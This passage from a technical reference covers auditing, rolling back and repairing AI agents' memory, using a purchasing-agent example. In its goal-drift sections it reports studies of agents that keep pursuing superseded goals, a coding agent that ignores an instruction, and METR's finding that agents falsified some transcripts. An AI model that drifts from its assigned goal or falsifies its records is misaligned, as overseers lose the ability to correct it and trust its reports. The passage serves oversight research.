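| On what authority? | Nothing | The role controls the packaging budget, but the warehouse manager sets the minimum strength of boxes |
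| What counts as done? | A 10% cut | Nobody recorded the starting figure or how to measure the cut |
| When does it lapse? | 30 June, with no year | It lapsed 76 days ago |
| Which limits apply? | None | Boxes must still meet the minimum strength |

The missing measure matters most. Suppose the company spent £50,000 on packaging for 10,000 parcels in the second half of 2025, and £44,000 for 8,000 parcels in the first half of 2026. Total spending fell by 12%, so the company met the target by that measure. But the cost per parcel rose from £5.00 to £5.50, so an agent using cost per parcel would find that the company had missed the target and keep looking for cheaper boxes. The goal should have ended on 30 June whether or not the company met the target.

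A better entry would have been: "Until 30 June 2026, reduce packaging cost per parcel to £4.50 or less, from £5.00 in late 2025. Use only boxes that meet the warehouse's strength standard." It would also have named the owner and the source of the agent's permission to change box types.

The auditor then looks for actions the agent took and notes it saved because of the goal. In April, the agent placed a standing order for thinner boxes and saved a note that "operations prefers thin boxes". Both remain after the goal ends. The company has to cancel the order with the supplier and decide separately how much of the agent's memory to clear.

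### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have measured in simulations how agents fail to stop pursuing an old goal. Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The two goals required different stocks, so the trades showed which goal the agent was following.

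In one setting, each agent was assigned a goal of either making profit or cutting emissions, and news articles and investors' emails pushed it towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measured how much less of the budget went into stocks serving the assigned goal than in a run without pressure. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores averaged over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those assigned emissions. Reminding the agent that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift. A short stored goal is more like the plain prompt than the one with the reminder.

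Another setting is closer to the packaging goal. The agent had to pursue profit temporarily, notice when the fund had met a stated condition, and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. Returning included selling the high-emission stocks it had bought. The score for failing to do so was

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(\psi_e - \psi_b,\ 0)$$

where $\psi_e$ is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks and $\psi_b$ is the share in a run without the temporary goal. If the shares were 40% and 5%, for example, the score would be 0.35.

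Agents drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, and after 64 quarters it drifted only slightly by keeping old stocks. The purchasing agent could fail the same way if it bought normal boxes for new orders but left April's standing order running.

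*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, using ten runs for most tests. When those models worked from the start, they resisted the pressure almost perfectly. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters, with its history in their context, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift.

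When the temporary goal lasted 32 quarters and models inherited the same kind of history, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. Agents' statements of their goals had matched their scores well in the 2025 experiments, but these later results show why an auditor shouldn't rely on asking an agent which goal it is following.

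Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the system prompt partway through a run but left the history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually succeeded. Inherited history had less effect in a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room, where most models recovered. However, each test there had only five runs.

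*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing memory because it put the instruction in an AGENTS.md file. Three models each worked through 12 programming tasks, with ten runs per condition, while comments in the code gave arguments against the instruction. When the instruction was to skip a repeated security check for speed, GPT-5 mini was ignoring the instruction in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, and Grok Code Fast 1 did in one run out of ten. All three largely followed instructions that favoured security. Finding an entry in memory therefore doesn't prove that the agent follows it, especially if the entry conflicts with what the model learned in training.

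All three studies kept the goal in the model's context throughout each run. None tested a goal that had been stored for months and then retrieved for an unrelated task, and none tested a model released after 2025. They mostly measured whether agents abandoned a goal they should have kept, whereas the packaging goal should have ended. The studies do suggest that a record of past behaviour can keep an agent pursuing an old goal after the goal's text has changed, so the auditor should read the agent's saved transcripts and summaries as well as the entries labelled as goals.

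### How many entries to read

An auditor can read eight entries in a few minutes. If the store grows to 20,000, a random sample can show how common faults are. When a share $p$ of entries is faulty, the chance that $n$ random entries contain no fault is $(1-p)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$, this gives 299 entries. If all 299 are sound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%. For a limit of 5%, 59 sound entries are enough. One fault among the 299 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

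The formula is correct only if the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices only 80% of them needs 373 entries for the same 1% limit. The auditor also has to select entries at random, because the newest entries or the top search results may have fewer faults than the rest.

A 1% fault rate in a store of 20,000 entries still means 200 faulty entries, any of which could be serious. If exactly one entry wrongly let the agent skip approval, a sample of 299 would have a 1.5% chance of including it. The auditor would have to read 19,000 entries for a 95% chance. The company should therefore search the whole store for entries that grant permission, set a limit, ban something, name an approver or give the agent a goal, read all of those, and sample the rest.

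A sample from the memory store gives every entry the same chance of selection, even though the agent may read some entries every day and others never. Auditors can take a second sample from the retrieval log to estimate how often the agent retrieves faulty entries.

### Running a task with and without an entry

Reading an entry doesn't show whether it changes anything. To find out, the auditor can run the same task on two copies of the store, one with the entry and one without it, and with the ordering system disconnected. A model may answer differently each time, so each version needs several runs. If $q_1$ is the share of runs with the entry in which the agent chooses thin boxes, and $q_0$ is the share without it, the effect and its standard error over $n$ runs each are

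$$q_1 - q_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{q_1(1-q_1) + q_0(1-q_0)}{n}}$$

Suppose the agent chooses thin boxes in 14 of 20 runs with the packaging goal and in 4 of 20 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

When removing an entry has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. If the store holds both the packaging goal and the note that operations prefers thin boxes, removing either one may change nothing because the other has the same effect, so the auditor has to remove them together. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent built new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance, but also removing everything derived from them restored more.

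The test also has to include an order for which Supplier C made the cheapest offer, because the ban on Supplier C has no effect on an order for which it made no offer. When the auditor removes an entry, the search may return another in its place, which can also change the result. Replacing the removed entry with a neutral sentence avoids this.

For a test of the whole memory, Lin and colleagues require the agent to reach a minimum score, fixed beforehand, that it can't reach with memory switched off. Otherwise, the agent might pass without using its memory.

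Testing every entry with repeated runs is impractical. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for developers who work with coding agents, instead has a model review the transcript after each turn. The model gives each memory the agent received one of four verdicts: violated, shaped the result, not applicable, or no visible effect. *MemoSync* also keeps the review's findings separate from what the agent reported. In one example, the review flagged a broken rule after the agent entered a payment as 12.5 when amounts had to be in whole cents. These verdicts can help an auditor choose which entries to test with repeated runs, but a "shaped" verdict is only the model's opinion that the memory affected the result.

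### Who should do the audit

An agent that edits its own memory can compound its mistakes. Lam and colleagues warn that repeated summarising gradually distorts facts, and that an agent may reinforce poor routines or save things it made up as knowledge. They recommend separating the process that changes memory from the one that checks it. As with retiring memories, the agent can propose corrections, but it shouldn't be the only editor of the record that people use to judge it. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though on a small scale.

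*Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system that records every model call and tool action in append-only files and rebuilds its current state by replaying them. A correction adds a line and leaves the old one in place, and a separate tool lets people examine the history. These files are good for auditing, but names in them would be hard to erase on request.

The owner of a memory entry is the best judge of its content. For example, the legal department, rather than a technician, can say whether a ban still applies. But someone who doesn't benefit from a stored goal should check whether it has lapsed, because a head of operations may be happy to let the agent keep saving money. After a serious incident, a company may need outside investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to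 lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

A model can help review large numbers of memories, preferably in a separate role. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives an "auditor" model candidate memories with the task history behind them and tells it to reject most of them. But the prompt's criterion is practical value, such as preventing an expensive failure, so a goal with no owner and no end date could pass easily if it looked useful.

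Model reviewers also make mistakes on simpler questions. Saebo and colleagues found that searching for fixed patterns in the code detected violations more reliably than a model judge. Ordinary software should therefore check dates, staff numbers and blank fields. METR's investigators had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

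A reviewer who reads only the store can't learn that the head of operations dropped the packaging goal in a meeting. A model may also miss an entry that looks harmless when read alone but not when read with another. A person should therefore read a random sample of the entries the model passed. If the sample contains 299 entries and all are sound, fewer than 1% of the passed entries are likely to be faulty.

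### Memory that an auditor can't read

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists text, model weights, and hidden and vector representations as forms of memory. An embedding stored with its text is fairly easy to audit because the auditor can read the text. Auditing is harder when the embedding is the only copy of the memory.

Lin and colleagues give the example of MemT-1.0, in which each update changes a matrix of numbers, so an auditor can't find a sentence about Supplier A in it. Correcting a fact would require evidence of which updates led the model to recall it.

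Reading the original text may not be enough either. Some systems save the intermediate results a model computes while reading, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which reusing these results sometimes led to different decisions than recomputing them from the same visible text. This happened because the saved results also carried information from the context in which the model first computed them. An audit of such a system has to record what went into the saved results and which model produced them.

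When memory is stored in a model's weights, an auditor can only ask questions and observe behaviour. A model that answers "£5,000" when asked for the approval limit has learned the old rule, but one that answers differently might still give the old limit in response to another question. The company should therefore keep limits, bans and goals as text, even if its memory software also offers a compressed form.

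## Choosing how much to reset

The September audit found a lapsed packaging goal and a note that the agent had saved because of it. Deleting those two entries would remove the fault and keep the rest of the store. If a faulty summariser had instead been rewriting entries since July, nobody could identify all the bad ones, so the company would have to delete far more.

| Reset | What it removes | Good memory it loses | When it fits |
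|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the session | The transcript, tool results and working notes | Unfinished work on the current task | The fault hasn't reached the long-term store |
| Delete chosen entries | The entries somebody names | None, if the list is right | Somebody has located the fault, and nothing depends on it |
| Restore one entry's earlier version | Later changes to that entry | Correct details added since | A bad merge or rewrite spoiled an entry that used to be right |
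| Roll the whole store back to a snapshot | Everything written or changed since | All sound entries and corrections since | The company knows when the fault began, but not everything it affected |
| Wipe the store and refill it from authoritative sources | Everything | Whatever no source holds, such as the portal workaround | Nobody knows when the fault began, or it is older than every snapshot |

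### Questions to settle first

The company should first ask whether anyone can identify the faulty entries. If so, it can delete or restore them individually, as long as no other entries depend on them.

Ordinary memory software does little about entries that depend on a deleted or changed entry. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced source entries on two benchmarks and checked what happened to the summaries, cached results and skills built on them. Six existing systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available to the agent.

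Rolling back an agent's memory requires knowing when the fault began, because any snapshot taken after the first bad write contains the fault. The date may come from a change log, such as the day the summariser was upgraded, or from the oldest bad entry. If the evidence narrows the date only to within a few days, a snapshot from before that period is safer.

The company also has to decide which rules must survive. The legal department banned Supplier C on 26 January, so restoring a snapshot from 20 January would remove the ban. A snapshot from May would bring back the packaging goal. Restoring a snapshot taken before M. Hallam's erasure request in October would put Hallam's name back in the store. Lin and colleagues therefore define a correct rollback as one that applies today's restrictions to yesterday's memory:

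$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

Here $M_{t_0}$ is the memory at the earlier time, $L$ is the part the agent can use, and $P_t$ applies every erasure and withdrawal of access in force now. $P_t$ covers Hallam's name but not the ban, which is a newer entry that the company has to copy forward.

### A new version at every write

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo et al., 2026) adds whole-store rollback to Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Whenever the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem logs the change, saves a snapshot of the entire store as a new version, and moves a pointer called HEAD to that version. Every read uses the version at HEAD. To roll back, ChronoMem loads an older snapshot and moves HEAD to it, so the agent can no longer retrieve anything added after that snapshot.

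A user can give a version number or ask in words, for example to go back to before the agent learned about a trip to Paris. For requests in words, ChronoMem searches short descriptions of what changed in each version, once by keyword and once by embedding. It combines the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\text{RRF}(v) = \frac{1}{k_0 + r_{\text{keyword}}(v)} + \frac{1}{k_0 + r_{\text{embedding}}(v)}$$

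The two $r$ terms are the version's ranks in the two lists, and $k_0$ is usually 60. A version ranked second on both lists scores 0.032, slightly more than the 0.031 for a version ranked first on one and tenth on the other. A separate model then reorders the best candidates.

To test this, Su and colleagues adapted two benchmarks of long interactions, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent first took in the whole history, then received a request to return to an earlier state. The request didn't include a date or version number. The agent then had to answer questions as if nothing after that state had happened.

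ChronoMem's weak point was choosing the right version. On LoCoMo, it picked the right one for 20.5% of requests, compared with 12.0% without the reordering model, and came within two versions of it for 31.2%. On MemoryAgentBench, the paper's table gives 33.4% for the exact version, but its text gives 39.4%.

The answers were better than those from other methods. The ranges cover three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

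| Method | LoCoMo, F1 | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer as of the earlier state | 0.9–2.8% | 0–1.2% |
| The same, with the full history in the prompt | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Similarity search over the history | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

ChronoMem also produced the best summaries of the earlier history, though it beat similarity search on LoCoMo by only 0.02–0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale.

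These scores don't show that the rollbacks were correct. ChronoMem usually restored the wrong version, so many right answers probably came from facts that the wrong version also contained. Su and colleagues planned to report how often answers used later facts, which would have settled this, but the results don't include it. They also don't show how well the agent answers when somebody supplies the correct version number, as a company's administrator would.

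ChronoMem deletes all later versions after a rollback, so picking the wrong version is hard to undo. Somebody might be able to rebuild the deleted versions from the log, but the paper describes no command for this. A company using such a system should choose versions by number and save a separate copy before rolling back.

Taking a snapshot at every write also uses storage. If 1,000 writes each add one entry and each snapshot is a full copy, the store ends up with about 500,000 copies of entries. Su and colleagues promise an analysis of these overheads but don't report one. They also didn't test many users writing at once. ChronoMem can't undo an order that the agent has already sent.

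### Undoing one entry or one session

Google's Memory Bank, formerly sold under the Vertex AI name, keeps versions of individual entries, not of the whole store. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the service saves a fixed copy whenever software creates or changes an entry, and a developer can restore any copy by its identifier. If a language model extracted the entry, the copy also shows what the model took from the source before merging it with older text, which helps developers tell whether an error came from the extraction or the merge.

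Suppose the nightly job had merged "Supplier A quotes £110 per office chair" with a quote for desks. Restoring the version from before the merge would fix the price without affecting the other entries. But if three entries were wrong, the developer would have to restore each one and deal separately with any summary based on them.

Google's announcement, *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, compares the feature's rollback to the "revert" command in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Git's revert adds a new change that undoes an old one, so a mistaken revert is easy to undo. Su and colleagues compare ChronoMem's rollback to Git's "reset", which returns to an earlier version and drops the changes made after it.

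Revisions last 365 days by default. If the agent replaces Hallam's name with a successor's, Hallam's could remain in the revisions for a year unless the company sets a shorter period. After somebody deletes an entry, its revisions remain available for up to 48 hours, so a company that discovers a wrongful deletion three days later needs its own backup.

A narrower option is to rewind a session, which ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes as undoing a chosen request and every request after it. The software restores the session's state and files and leaves the undone requests out of the model's later input, but keeps them in the log. It doesn't restore user-level or application-wide state, or anything in outside systems.

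A developer may not expect some settings to survive a rewind. Suppose an employee turns off purchase confirmations during a session, and the software saves the choice as "user:skip_confirmation". Rewinding the session removes the conversation, but confirmations stay off in every later session. The documentation also warns against rewinding an active session, because the function doesn't update the state, files and log in a single step.

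### Three faulty entries out of forty

Suppose an auditor finds 3 faulty entries among the 40 that the agent has written since the last good snapshot. The company can delete only those 3, delete them and everything based on them, or roll back to the snapshot.

| Choice | If nothing depends on the three | If 12 later entries depend on them |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the three | No faults remain; keeps 37 good entries | 12 tainted entries remain; keeps 25 good ones |
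| Delete the three and their dependents | Same result | No faults remain if the links are complete; keeps 25 good entries |
| Roll back | No faults remain; loses 37 good entries | No faults remain; loses 25 good entries |

In the first case, rollback only does harm, unless the auditor has missed other faults. Suppose leaving a bad entry is ten times as harmful as losing a good one. Rollback would then be better only if at least four of the other 37 entries were also faulty.

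The second case depends on how many links the software recorded. Let $d$ be the share of dependent entries that it can trace, $H$ the cost of leaving a tainted entry in use, and $G$ the cost of losing a good one. Rollback costs less when

$$12(1-d)H > 25G$$

With no links, rollback is better once a tainted entry is just over twice as harmful as a lost one. If the software can trace 80% of the dependents, it misses 2.4 of the 12 on average, and a tainted entry would have to be more than ten times as harmful for rollback to be better. For an agent that handles purchases, the harm could easily exceed that threshold if the tainted entries concern approvals, but not if they concern table formats.

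More frequent snapshots would reduce the number of good entries lost in a rollback. The three faults and their 12 dependents make 15 bad entries, so if the first fault was the 26th of 40 writes, every entry from that point on is bad. A system that kept a version for every write could return to the 25th without losing any good entries.

With only 40 entries, the company can do better than either method alone by restoring the snapshot, then having a person read the 40 entries and copy back the sound ones. At two minutes per entry, this takes 80 minutes. The formula is useful when there are too many entries to review this way, such as 4,000.

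In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) experimented with an agent that built new skills from old ones. When they deleted the harmful original skills but left the skills built from them, the agent recovered only 17% of its lost performance.

### How far a deletion should spread

If the system records too many links, deleting one source removes too many entries. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) treats everything the model saw while writing an entry as a source of that entry. This is the only safe rule if the company must remove every trace of something, since nobody can tell which part of the input influenced the model. But deleting one source then removes every entry the model wrote with that source in view.

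If the company deletes a random share $p$ of the original messages, an entry with $f$ sources survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

When $p$ is 1%, an entry written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 100 messages has a 37% chance. In a test by Ameur and colleagues on ten LoCoMo conversations, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had processed four messages at a time. Lin and colleagues add that the F1 score for answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message windows.

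A company can therefore make later resets easier by having its software write memories from a few messages at a time. Its nightly job that merges entries into one summary makes resets harder. If the 12 dependents in the example were all summaries of long sessions, most would also contain sound information, which the model could recover by rewriting the summaries from the surviving messages.

Zhao and colleagues' system, MemoRepair, follows this approach. It withdraws every dependent entry before repairing anything, then returns only those that pass a check. Even when it attempted every feasible repair, only 24.6–48.8% of the candidates returned to use on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, and 5.5–35.6% on MemoryArena, which tests long-running memory. At the ToolBench rates, 3 to 6 of the 12 entries would come back, so the company shouldn't count on rebuilding most of them.

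### Repairing the actions as well as the memory

A bad entry may already have affected an answer or an order by the time somebody finds it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a repair that follows links between memories, as PACMI does, but continues into the agent's plans, tool calls and answers. The system receives the list of faulty entries from somebody else and then works in five steps:

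1. Build a graph from the agent's logs, showing which memories and results each step used.
2. Follow the links forward from the faulty entries to everything they may have affected.
3. Keep any affected item that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. Delete the faulty entries, and quarantine derived entries that have no other support and still contain a faulty detail.
5. Rerun only the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

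The third step prevents unnecessary deletion, but it is lenient because it keeps an item if at least one source is unaffected, even if that source supports only part of the content. For example, a plan to buy 40 chairs with one signature might rest on a correct price and an outdated approval limit. The system would keep the plan because the price is still correct.

Wang and colleagues planted faults in 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer support tasks. They counted a task as fixed if the new answer was correct. They then repeated the last request with the repaired memory to see if the failure returned.

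| Method | Tasks fixed | Failure returned, among fixed tasks | Good memories kept | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| A model chooses what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

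Wiping the store did badly because the answers often depended on good memories, and nobody replaced them after the wipe. Refilling the store from authoritative sources might do much better. The comparison also didn't test deleting only the known faults and asking the last question again, an obvious alternative that takes little work.

The ranking changes if a repair has to last. With GPT-4o, dependency-guided repair produced lasting fixes in 62.7% of all tasks, compared with 68.0% when a model chose the repairs and 78.0% when the system reran nearly every step. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, dependency-guided repair and the model's choices were almost level, and with Qwen3.6-27B, dependency-guided repair was well ahead.

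Most of the repeat failures came from stale entries, where a failed update had left the old value in place. The failure returned in 25 of the 32 stale-entry tasks that the system had fixed (78.1%). Removing the old value may have left the store without a current one. After deleting the purchasing agent's £5,000 limit, the software should therefore also fetch the new limit from the policy register.

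The benchmark hardly tested the clean-up of derived memories. Of the 143 that the faults might have affected, 141 had other support, and the system quarantined none. The system also can't take back an order that has already been sent. *MemTX (2026)*, a similar system, reverses an action if the tool allows it and otherwise records the action as a leak, but it can't repair anything whose links nobody recorded.

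A full rerun takes 24 model calls, which cost little compared with a wrongly approved order. The company can reserve selective repair for faults that affect thousands of tasks.

### Resets on a schedule and resets for cause

The company can also reset memory at fixed intervals, which removes errors that no audit noticed. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, performance rose for three rounds as skills accumulated, then fell, without triggering any alarm, to only two points above the first round.

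However, checking each skill before the agent could use it led to a final score ten points above the best round without checks, so even a perfectly timed reset would have done worse than checking. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks for learning and 25 for the final test.

Each scheduled wipe also discards useful memories, and it doesn't fix the cause of the errors. If the summariser is faulty, new errors will appear the next night.

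A rough calculation, done for this reference, shows when a schedule makes sense. Let $C$ be the cost of one reset, including the lost knowledge, $\lambda$ the number of new faults per day that no other check finds, and $h$ the daily cost of each. With a reset every $T$ days, a fault lasts $T/2$ days on average, so the cost per day is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

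$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}$$

If a reset costs £400 and a hidden fault appears every 90 days and costs £20 a day, the best interval between resets is 60 days. If better checks reduce hidden faults to one every 360 days, the best interval becomes 120 days. The company has to guess how often hidden faults appear, but a guess four times too high only halves the interval.

Resets for cause need a measurable trigger, such as a failed audit sample, a lower score on a regular test or the discovery of a compromised source. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills (2026)* describes software that applies such a trigger automatically. It tests each revised skill and keeps the current version if the revision scores worse. Comparing versions matters because small losses can build up. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills (2026)* found that repeated rewriting without feedback made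 expert-written skills worse, and traced the decline to lost details that the model couldn't have supplied itself. Keeping the original version lets the company restore those details.

It makes sense to clear the purchasing agent's interaction memory on a schedule, because each session has a natural end and the promotion process has already saved what matters. The long-term store should be reset only when there is a specific reason. Every few months, the company can also rebuild a copy of the store from the policy register, the staff directory and the owners' records, and compare it with the live one. The differences will include faults that nobody had noticed, which staff can correct, and useful knowledge that exists nowhere else, which a real wipe would have destroyed.

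## Carrying out a reset and checking that it worked

Suppose the audit on 14 September 2026 finds dozens of distorted entries besides the lapsed packaging goal, and nobody can tell when the faults began. The company decides to wipe the purchasing agent's long-term store and refill it from authoritative sources. The refilled store must include the ban on Supplier C and leave out the packaging goal. Deleting the rows takes seconds. Most of the work is keeping other software from writing the old material back and checking whether the agent now behaves differently.

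### The steps and their reasons

1. Authorise the reset. One person records the reason, what has to go, what has to stay and who can call a halt. The owners of the rules that stay, such as the legal department, confirm them before anybody deletes anything.
2. Stop new work. The software sends new requests to a buyer, because otherwise there will always be another open task.
3. Finish open tasks or hand them to a person. An open session still has old entries in its context window and can act on them after the wipe.
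4. Freeze writes. The database refuses writes from every account, including scheduled jobs.
5. Save a snapshot that the agent can't read. With writes frozen, nothing changes while the software makes the copy. If the agent could search the snapshot, the wipe would achieve nothing.
6. Withdraw stored credentials. A password still works after somebody deletes it from memory, so the company has to cancel it in the system that issued it.
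7. Remove the entries and everything made from them.
8. Reload current rules from authoritative sources, with bans and limits first.
9. Test the agent with the ordering system disconnected.
10. Return it to work under closer supervision, with new credentials, since the tests cover only requests that somebody thought of.
11. Keep a way to undo the reset until a fixed date, in case the wipe removed knowledge that no other source held.

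If an attacker may be using the agent's login, the company should cancel credentials first and accept that some tasks will stop halfway.

Some tasks are too long to finish before a reset and too complicated to hand over. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Yao and colleagues that returns a session to a point before the deleted record affected it, then replays the later steps without that record. This works only if the software can reproduce those steps exactly.

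### What breaks in a different order

Suppose an administrator wipes the store without freezing writes. The nightly summary job starts at 01:00 and reads 200 entries, including the packaging goal. The wipe happens at 01:05. At 01:10 the job writes its summary, which records that operations wants cheaper boxes. This restores the old goal with a new identifier and that night's date, so it looks like the most current entry in the store.

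The company can block this summary by giving the store a generation number that goes up with every reset. Each job records the number when it starts, and the database rejects any write with an old number. A list of deleted identifiers wouldn't catch the summary.

| Swapped steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Snapshot before the freeze | The snapshot lacks the last few entries, so an undo loses them |
| Wipe before open tasks end | A session that read the goal earlier orders thin boxes and saves a note about them |
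| Credentials withdrawn before open tasks end | A supplier receives an order that the ordering system never records |
| Reload before the wipe | The wipe removes the ban with everything else |
| Return to work before the reload | The agent can buy from Supplier C on its first morning |

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for cleaning the memory before changing the model's weights, because training alongside the old memories could teach the model the same material again. Its software first blocks the unwanted memories from every search. It then removes what depends on them, deletes the originals with their embeddings, and rebuilds the search index once the block list exceeds 100 memories. After that, it trains the model to forget. The reasoning is plausible, but the reported experiments don't test the reverse order, so nobody knows how much harm it would do.

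### Where removed memory survives

| Place | How the packaging goal could return | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and other entries | A June summary says operations wants cheaper boxes | Delete it, or rewrite it from surviving sources |
| Embeddings and the search index | A search still finds the deleted entry, or text saved beside its embedding | Rebuild the index |
| Caches | The software reuses a saved answer that recommends thin boxes | Empty them |
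| Backups | A routine restore brings back the old store | Repeat the deletion after every restore |
| Logs that software reads again | A job extracts memories from old transcripts | Bar the job from anything older than the reset |
| Other agents' stores | The stock agent copied the goal and passes it back | Search those stores too |
| Model weights | The company trained a model on the agent's transcripts | Go back to the earlier model, or retrain without them |

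The first row of this table has the best evidence. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent invented secret codes, let the software build a summary, and then deleted the record that contained each code. A matched agent went through the same process but never received the code. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-7B gave the deleted code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar wording. The matched agent never gave the code, which rules out guessing.

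The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the "summary" was the original records joined word for word. In a second, more informative experiment, the software kept the three parts of each code in separate entries, along with the public rule for combining them, and no entry held the full code. Three models still reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases. When the software left out one part, they never produced the whole code, but they revealed the first part in 69–104 of every 104 cases.

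Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery of the record's contents to zero. But the software had a complete list of each summary's sources, which few companies have. A company can wipe the entire memory store without such a list, but it still has to find copies kept elsewhere.

Saleh and colleagues also tested a filter that compares each new entry with a keyed fingerprint of the deleted text, so the system can recognise the text without keeping a readable copy. The filter stopped the agent from saving the code again, but didn't remove it from the summary that already contained it. It also matches only exact wording, so it would block "Cut packaging costs 10% by 30 June" but accept "Spend a tenth less on boxes".

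*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) adds that, however thoroughly its memory is cleaned, an agent may find the deleted information again by searching, calling a database or following an old link. If the purchasing agent can read the company's email archive, it can find the January message that set the packaging goal. The company can limit that search or mark the message as superseded.

### Picking out the right entries

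The company can wipe the purchasing agent's entire store, but it has to remove only a few entries from the stock agent's store and leave the rest. Memory software often handles this kind of selective deletion badly.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tested thirteen set-ups on 385 difficult cases. In each case, a system had to replace, hide or delete something, and Yang then checked whether its first ten search results left out the old text and kept what should remain. The main comparison was between systems that made these changes by fixed rules and systems that consulted a language model each time.

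| Type of case | Lethe | Mem0 | Lethe with a model at deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar identifiers, only one to remove | 82% | 31% | 79% |
| One identifier written in different ways | 5% | 47% | 92% |
| One name in different scripts | 0% | 55% | 100% |
| All 385 cases | 63.4% | 68.3% | 91.7% |

A third system, LangGraph's store, rose from 62.9% to 93.2% with the same addition. Where a system used the model mattered as much as whether it used one. A-MEM, which uses a model when it saves entries, passed every case with names in different scripts but none with similar identifiers. In the purchasing example, the software has to recognise "M. Hallam" and "HALLAM, M" as the same person without also deleting Hallamshire Office Supplies.

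Yang's conclusion that about a third of precise deletions leak without a model somewhat overstates the problem. Without a model, all three systems failed all 40 cases that required changing half of an entry, but they scored 70–76% on the rest. Yang also developed Lethe, and DeepSeek-V3 both drafted most of the cases and served as the model at deletion. The gain from using the model was larger on the hand-written cases, which is evidence against the model having done well just because it had drafted the material. On 77 cases written by outsiders, however, the gain was only 12 points for Lethe and 18 for LangGraph.

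The whole run cost about $0.17 in model calls, so a company could easily afford to have a model suggest what to delete. A person should check its suggestions first, since a wrong deletion may remove a rule without anyone noticing.

### Removing information from memory and weights

Machine unlearning removes particular information from a model's weights. Wang and colleagues use the term "agentic unlearning" for removing it from both the weights and stored memory. They are concerned about "backflow", in which either the model regenerates forgotten material from its weights and the agent saves it as a new memory, or old memories bring the material back into the model's answers.

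One experiment used an 8-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. To alter the weights, researchers trained the model to answer the questions to be forgotten as a randomly initialised model would, while still answering other questions correctly. Cleaning the memory lowered the accuracy of answers drawn from it from 78% to 14% on the questions to be forgotten, and left accuracy almost unchanged on the others.

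For the agent as a whole, cleaning the memory alone did little:

| What the researchers changed | Correct answers on questions to forget | Correct answers on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% |

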